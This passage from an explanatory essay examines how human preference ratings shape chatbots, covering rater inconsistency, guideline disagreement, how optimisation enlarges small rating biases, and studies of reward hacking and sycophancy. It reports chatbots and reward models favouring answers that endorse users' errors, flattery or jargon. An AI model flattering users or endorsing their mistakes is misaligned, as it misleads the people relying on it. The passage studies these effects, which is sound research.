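They looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. For the other dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used several definitions of inconsistency, always comparing a rater with herself:

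| Dataset | What counted as inconsistent | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Scores at least 15 points apart for similar prompts | 54.9% of 43,933 pairs |
| PRISM | Scores at least 15 points apart for the same model's identical answer to the same prompt | 44 cases |
| PluriHarms | Ratings at least 15 points apart for similar prompts | 35.7% of 673 comparisons |
| PluriHarms | Ratings more than 30 points apart for prompts judged equivalent | 16.7% of 281 comparisons |
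| PluriHarms | A rating more than 15 points lower for the prompt judged more harmful | 7.9% of 392 comparisons |

The 54.9% probably overstates how unstable people's preferences are. It comes from pairs matched by prompt, so it apparently includes many cases in which someone scored two different answers differently, which is not inconsistent. The 44 cases with identical answers are better evidence. The researchers attributed 25 of them to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

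The last two rows are based on only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another. Only the first mentioned ignoring alarms, though the second also asked how to suppress automatic shutdowns.

### What filtering changed

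The best-known results of the study are that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures come from PluriHarms. They use yet another measure, which compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or harm to children, with how much they vary overall:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size

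Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They also required each rater to have scored at least five prompts in a theme. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they would across randomly chosen prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores varied less within themes.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's summary presents the full 13.19-point gap as the shift that filtering produces.

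To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The figure of 18.6% would fit if the researchers had added the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or if their simulation had covered only about 91 prompts. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline prompts, 64% of them from the middle three of 11 harm levels, so verdicts would probably change less often on ordinary data.

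Even by the smaller figures, a check that appears neutral can move a dataset in one direction. A developer that kept only the more consistent raters would get stricter judgments of harm without deciding to. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a vendor couldn't use them to screen people in advance.

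The ratio may also penalise careful judgment. Suppose one rater scores a mild question about privacy at 20 and a request to stalk someone at 90, while another scores both at 85 because they concern privacy. The first rater has paid more attention to the difference between the prompts, but her scores vary more within the theme. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so we should expect such differences.

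None of these measures shows whether anyone disagreed with a rule. PluriHarms had no developer guidelines, and Li and colleagues told raters to use their own values. Even where guidelines exist, a developer that treated inconsistency as dissent would suspect Maria of disagreeing whenever she was tired, and would miss Tom's disagreement because he consistently applies the rule he dislikes.

### Asking what the rule requires and what the rater prefers

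To learn what Tom thinks, a developer could ask him two questions about each pair: which answer do the guidelines require, and which would you prefer if there were no guidelines? Suppose 100 raters judge the two cover letters and answer as follows:

| | Prefers A | Prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Says the guidelines require A | 35 | 55 |
| Says the guidelines require B | 5 | 5 |

An ordinary rating task would record about 90 choices for A. The second question reveals that 55 of those raters are like Tom, and that most of the group would rather receive B. It also separates disagreement from misunderstanding, since the ten people in the bottom row have misread the rule whatever they prefer. (The numbers are invented.)

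The developer could train on the answers to the first question and use the answers to the second to decide which rules to review. It could also test the third premise by checking whether raters who dislike a rule choose differently from other raters in cases that no rule covers. To do this, it would need to record who made each rating. A code for each rater would be enough, but the usual training record doesn't include one.

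A rater who has just said that the guidelines require answer A may say she prefers A too, just to seem consistent or agreeable. The developer can vary the order of the questions or put them to different people, though using different people means it can't tell which individuals disagree with the guidelines. The question about preference also needs the same safeguards as a survey of raters, such as a "no opinion" option. Adding this question should take much less time than a second rating because the rater has already read both answers.

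Giving each rater a code also makes it possible to show the same person an item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Their most thorough checks, which include repeat sessions a week or two later and interviews with raters, would roughly double the cost.

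### Asking raters to cite the rule

*Let Guidelines Guide You* tests a different design. Raters mark which guidelines apply to an item but never see the possible labels, and the researchers work out the label afterwards. For the cover letters, a rater would mark B as claiming personal experience, and the developer's software would turn that into a preference for A. If the developer later dropped its rule against such claims, it could recalculate the preference without hiring anyone to rate the letters again, as long as raters had marked everything else that mattered.

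The labels are kept hidden because a rater who has to give both a label and a rule may choose the label she likes and then look for a rule to justify it.

In a small trial, four people judged whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Two chose labels in the usual way, and the other two chose from 12 guidelines. The pair who chose labels said they increasingly relied on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. They may still have been applying their training, but no one could tell from their labels.

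The pair who chose guidelines disagreed about which ones applied in 115 cases. In 66 of these, or 57%, their choices led to the same label, so ordinary annotation would have recorded agreement. After discussion, they resolved 72 cases by adopting one person's choice and 25 by settling on a guideline that neither had chosen. Collecting this extra information was slow, since a batch of 100 sentences took them about 150 minutes, compared with about 60 for the other pair.

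The trial had only two people in each group, so it can't reliably estimate how often raters agree for different reasons. Nobody asked the raters whether they thought the guidelines were right, either. Tom and Maria would both mark B as claiming personal experience, so citing a rule shows how a rater applied it, and a separate question is needed to find out whether the rater agrees with it.

### Giving raters different instructions

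A developer can also measure a rule's effect by giving it to a random half of the raters. If 90% of those with the rule choose response A and 40% of those without it do, the rule accounts for the 50-percentage-point difference. Röttger and colleagues did something similar in their hate speech experiment. Neither design shows which raters disagree with the rule, because each rater sees only one version of the guidelines.

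The method is most useful for cases the rule doesn't cover. Suppose it doesn't cover warm openings, and both groups also judge pairs in which one response opens warmly and the other plainly. A preference that came from ordinary taste would appear equally in both groups. If raters who have the rule choose the warm opening more often than the others do, they may be compensating for a rule they find too cold. If they choose it less often, they are probably applying the rule's intent to openings as well.

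To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 56% versus 50%, the developer would need about 1,100 independent ratings in each group. The ratings made without the rule may be useless for training, so this is mostly a research expense. The developer could limit it by testing only a few disputed rules at a time.

### Comparing the rules with public opinion

A developer can also ask for the views of people who have never worked under its rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. It reports that they "largely agree with the Spec", and that OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI had previously run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

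If most people agree with most of the rules, raters who follow them should cause less drift from users' preferences. But particular rules can still draw strong objections, and the developer ran the survey and chose which changes to adopt. The survey also doesn't measure the views of contractors, who may differ from the public in age, country or education and have seen the rules applied to far more conversations than survey respondents have.

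The survey shows that a developer can treat disagreement as a reason to revise a rule while still expecting raters to apply the current version.

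## Whether the drift reaches the trained model

Suppose a finished dataset favours warm openings 56% of the time, although the developer has no preference, and no check has removed this bias. Users will see the bias only if the chatbot learns it in training, which is the fifth premise. Stronger signals might outweigh the bias during training, or training might make it much larger than it was in the ratings.

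### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

A reward model trained on this dataset would score warm openings about 0.24 higher than plain ones. The advantage is slight in any one comparison, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores a huge number of the chatbot's answers and gives the same bonus to every one that opens warmly.

How far the chatbot then moves depends on how hard the developer optimises. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot departs from the model they started with. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* both analyse, training changes the odds of one answer against another as follows:

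new odds = old odds × exp(d/λ)

Here d is the difference between the answers' scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot initially opens warmly half the time, and warm and plain openings have no other differences that affect the score. The table gives the share of warm openings after training. The last two columns use the earlier example, in which a taste shared by all raters produced a rate of 60% and dissenting raters raised it to 63%.

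| Penalty λ | Ratings favour warmth 56% | Ratings favour warmth 60% | Ratings favour warmth 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 88% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |

With a penalty of 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split, but with a penalty of 0.1, a lean that a casual reader of the ratings would miss appears in nine out of ten answers. The dissenters add three percentage points at first, about five in the middle rows, and only about one in the last row, where the common taste alone nearly determines the outcome.

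Real training only approximates this formula, and Shapira and colleagues identify conditions under which a lean grows little or shrinks. Optimisation can't enlarge a habit that the starting model never shows. If the chatbot opened warmly only 1% of the time, the 56% lean and a penalty of 0.1 would raise that share to about 10%, not 92%.

Strong optimisation can also favour a different kind of answer from weak optimisation. Suppose answers that agree with a user's mistake all score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 5. Agreeing answers average 1 and corrections average 0.5, so weak optimisation makes agreeing answers more common. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answer, which is the unusually good correction.

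Developers often repeat the cycle of collecting ratings and training on them. Lambert explains that ratings work best when they concern answers from a recent version of the model being trained, and cites Llama 2, which had 14 stages of data collection. A lean toward warm openings could build up over several rounds, but it might also level off. Once nearly every answer opens warmly, raters seldom have a plain one to reject, and those who found the chatbot too cold may be satisfied.

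### Agreement with the user, from ratings to answers

Raters somewhat favour answers that agree with the user, and chatbots often agree when they shouldn't, a fault known as sycophancy. Researchers have measured this tendency to favour agreement at each stage of training, though not all in one experiment.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features,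 but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

Users are often correct, so agreeing with them is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They studied Anthropic's dataset, votes by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset whose raters had been told to rely on their own opinions.

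| Dataset | Choices for the more agreeable answer, where the answers differed | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 52% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The gap is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's data, most of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is probably deserved. Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, clearly rewarded answers that endorsed bad moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and so teach it to models. They add that if raters correctly reward agreement with many valid claims, a reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general.

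Reward models show the tendency on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. On the rest, the correcting answers mostly scored higher.

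To see whether these scores would change a chatbot's behaviour, the researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer endorsed the error more often on questions where the reward model had scored endorsement higher, and less often on the others. The researchers had sorted the questions using a different model's answers, so the result is not circular. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning also endorsed users' errors more often than the corresponding model without that training.

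Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human ratings. As they optimised harder against it, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they gave it a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth, it selected more truthful answers. It could evidently detect truthful answers that it normally scored too low.

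Together, these studies are good evidence that a lean shared by many raters can pass through a reward model into a chatbot's answers. They do not show that raters' disagreement with guidelines caused the lean. Anthropic's raters had few rules to reject, Community Alignment's were told to follow their own taste, and Chatbot Arena's voters were not working for anyone. A lean caused by such disagreement could reach the answers the same way, if one exists.

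The preference for agreement may also differ in strength when rating is outsourced. Anthropic's raters judged replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this strengthens the preference, because a rater whose message states a mistaken belief may hold that belief. Project Lily's contractors rate replies to other people's messages, so by this reasoning they should favour agreement less.

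A sycophantic chatbot is not proof of sycophantic ratings, because the prompt can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no retraining or change to the ratings.

### Reward models and lists

Reward models sometimes seem to give a feature far more weight than raters do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they used a list, and the reward models scored the answer with the list higher in 89.5%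 of them.

Much of the jump from 65.5% to 89.5% could come from how the two figures are calculated rather than from exaggeration. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% rate perfectly would score the list about 0.64 higher in every such pair, so it would be counted as preferring the list 100% of the time. People also mostly preferred the lists in the researchers' test pairs.

The results for jargon are better evidence that a reward model can favour a feature more than people want. When only one of the two answers in a training pair used jargon, raters preferred it just 54.4% of the time. Yet when three people judged each of 100 test pairs, the reward models contradicted the majority more than half of the time, usually by choosing the answer with more jargon. The test judges were not the people whose ratings trained the models, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between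 the two groups. Still, the models seem to have learned from a slight imbalance in the ratings to favour jargon more than most people would.

### Adding errors and corrections on purpose

Correlations between ratings and scores can mislead, so experiments that deliberately change the training signal are more convincing. The simplest add random errors to the labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, reward models trained with 75% random labels scored 0.743 on safety but only 0.548 on the hard chat comparisons, barely better than guessing. Random errors may therefore do the most harm to a reward model's ability to judge subtle differences between answers, including many differences in tone.

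Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove reward models' bias toward features such as length, jargon or flattery. They rewrote answers to exaggerate these features and always labelled the exaggerated versions as worse. After further training on these pairs, the models contradicted the human majority in 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in performance on a general benchmark.

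The experiment suggests that one-sided labels can reliably move a reward model. It also shows how developers could make the fifth premise fail, provided they know which feature to correct. A developer could easily count lists but would find it harder to define a preference for comforting falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a user's error, but this needs software that can distinguish endorsement from politeness.

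Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect on a trained chatbot, though they changed a model grader's instructions instead of people's ratings. From 3,602 values, such as empathy and social harmony, they selected 20 that were likely to make a grader reward sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, training with the emphasising rubrics had produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than training with the suppressing ones. Values chosen at random sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it. The effect was modest even though the 20 values were selected to produce one, and larger models may respond differently.

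None of these experiments tracks whether a known lean in the labels reaches a chatbot. A direct test would start with three copies of one preference dataset. The researchers would leave the first alone, reverse 5% of the choices at random in the second, and reverse the same number in the third, but only where a plain answer had beaten a warm one. They would then train a chatbot on each copy and count its warm openings. By varying the number of reversed choices, they could find the smallest lean that still affects the answers. In Buyl and colleagues' comparison, reward models kept most of the raters' priorities but the chatbots did not adopt them, so a clear effect on the reward model would not establish an effect on the chatbot.

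### InstructGPT's test with other raters

A chatbot might learn only the quirks of the few people who rated its answers. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues showed InstructGPT's answers to the unscreened raters, who had supplied no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did.

In a second test, the researchers divided their own raters into five groups and trained a reward model on the choices of four. The model correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices it had trained on. The difference is small, so the model had learned little that was specific to individual raters.

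But this test can't detect a bias that all five groups share. Suppose every group chooses the warm opening 56% of the time in cases where the developer has no preference. A reward model that always scores warmth higher will correctly predict 56% of the fifth group's choices in those cases, so it will do better on the test than an unbiased model that ignores warmth and predicts only 50%. OpenAI had selected all of these raters for their similarity to its researchers, which made them more likely to share a bias.

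The unscreened raters are a better check, but the same vendors supplied them for the same kind of paid work, presumably under similar instructions. Their comparison was also too easy to reveal a stylistic bias. People prefer the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so its answers could be somewhat too warm or too cautious without changing the outcome. In a more sensitive test, people who had never seen the guidelines would choose between two versions of InstructGPT that differed mainly in the suspected feature.

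### How much still depends on human ratings

If models did all the grading, raters' views of the guidelines would matter less. Only the developers know how close they are to grading this way. According to Lambert, many teams that are new to RLHF use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting new human ratings. Software can also decide which answer is preferred when it can check the answers, as in mathematics or a request to begin every sentence with the letter g. Developers also pay people to write prompts and difficult tasks, which doesn't require comparing answers.

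Tone is much harder to check with software, and OpenAI still pays Project Lily's contractors to judge it. The reports on the project don't establish whether those ratings train a reward model, test a model grader or only measure the finished chatbot. Tom's ratings influence the chatbot directly if they train a reward model, but otherwise affect it only through the developer's later decisions.

Raters who secretly let a chatbot choose make the division even less clear. But some ratings never influence a model. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data they did not use in their final models.

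Model graders don't face the job pressures that human raters do, but they can still be biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people and three commercial models to choose between a neutral answer and one rewritten to flatter the user. People chose the flattering answer about half of the time, and the models about 75–85% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier. They may have learned this preference from human ratings during training, but the study did not trace its source. The reward models in the same test chose flattery about as often as people did, so imitating raters does not obviously explain the commercial models' stronger preference.

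Human ratings can also shape a model grader that never trains on them, because developers usually judge a grader by comparing its ratings with people's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, accepted their sycophancy grader after it matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 answers. If a developer tests two otherwise equal graders against human ratings that favour warm openings, the grader that also favours them will match more of the ratings, and the developer will keep it.

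### What outsiders can examine

Outside researchers have few ways to check any of this on a commercial chatbot. Even open models come without full records of their human preference data, and Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of such data. Contracts with vendors often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Partly for this reason, Sharma and colleagues in 2023 and Bhattacharjee and colleagues in 2026 both used a dataset that Anthropic had collected by 2022 from raters who worked largely without guidelines.

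Publishing more comparisons would be of limited help, because researchers would also need to know which guidelines applied on the day of each rating and whether the rater agreed with them. *Rater State Bias* notes that available datasets also usually lack records of raters' workload or what they had seen earlier.

A developer could test this without releasing any users' conversations. It would survey its raters about a disputed rule, then train one reward model on ratings from those who accept the rule and a second on ratings from those who reject it. Both sets would have the same number of ratings and cover the same prompts and answers. If the two models gave similar scores to new answers that the rule doesn't cover, the raters' disagreement would have had little effect on what the models learned. If the second model consistently favoured the kind of answer those who reject the rule say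 they want, the developer could train a chatbot with each model and see whether users notice the difference.
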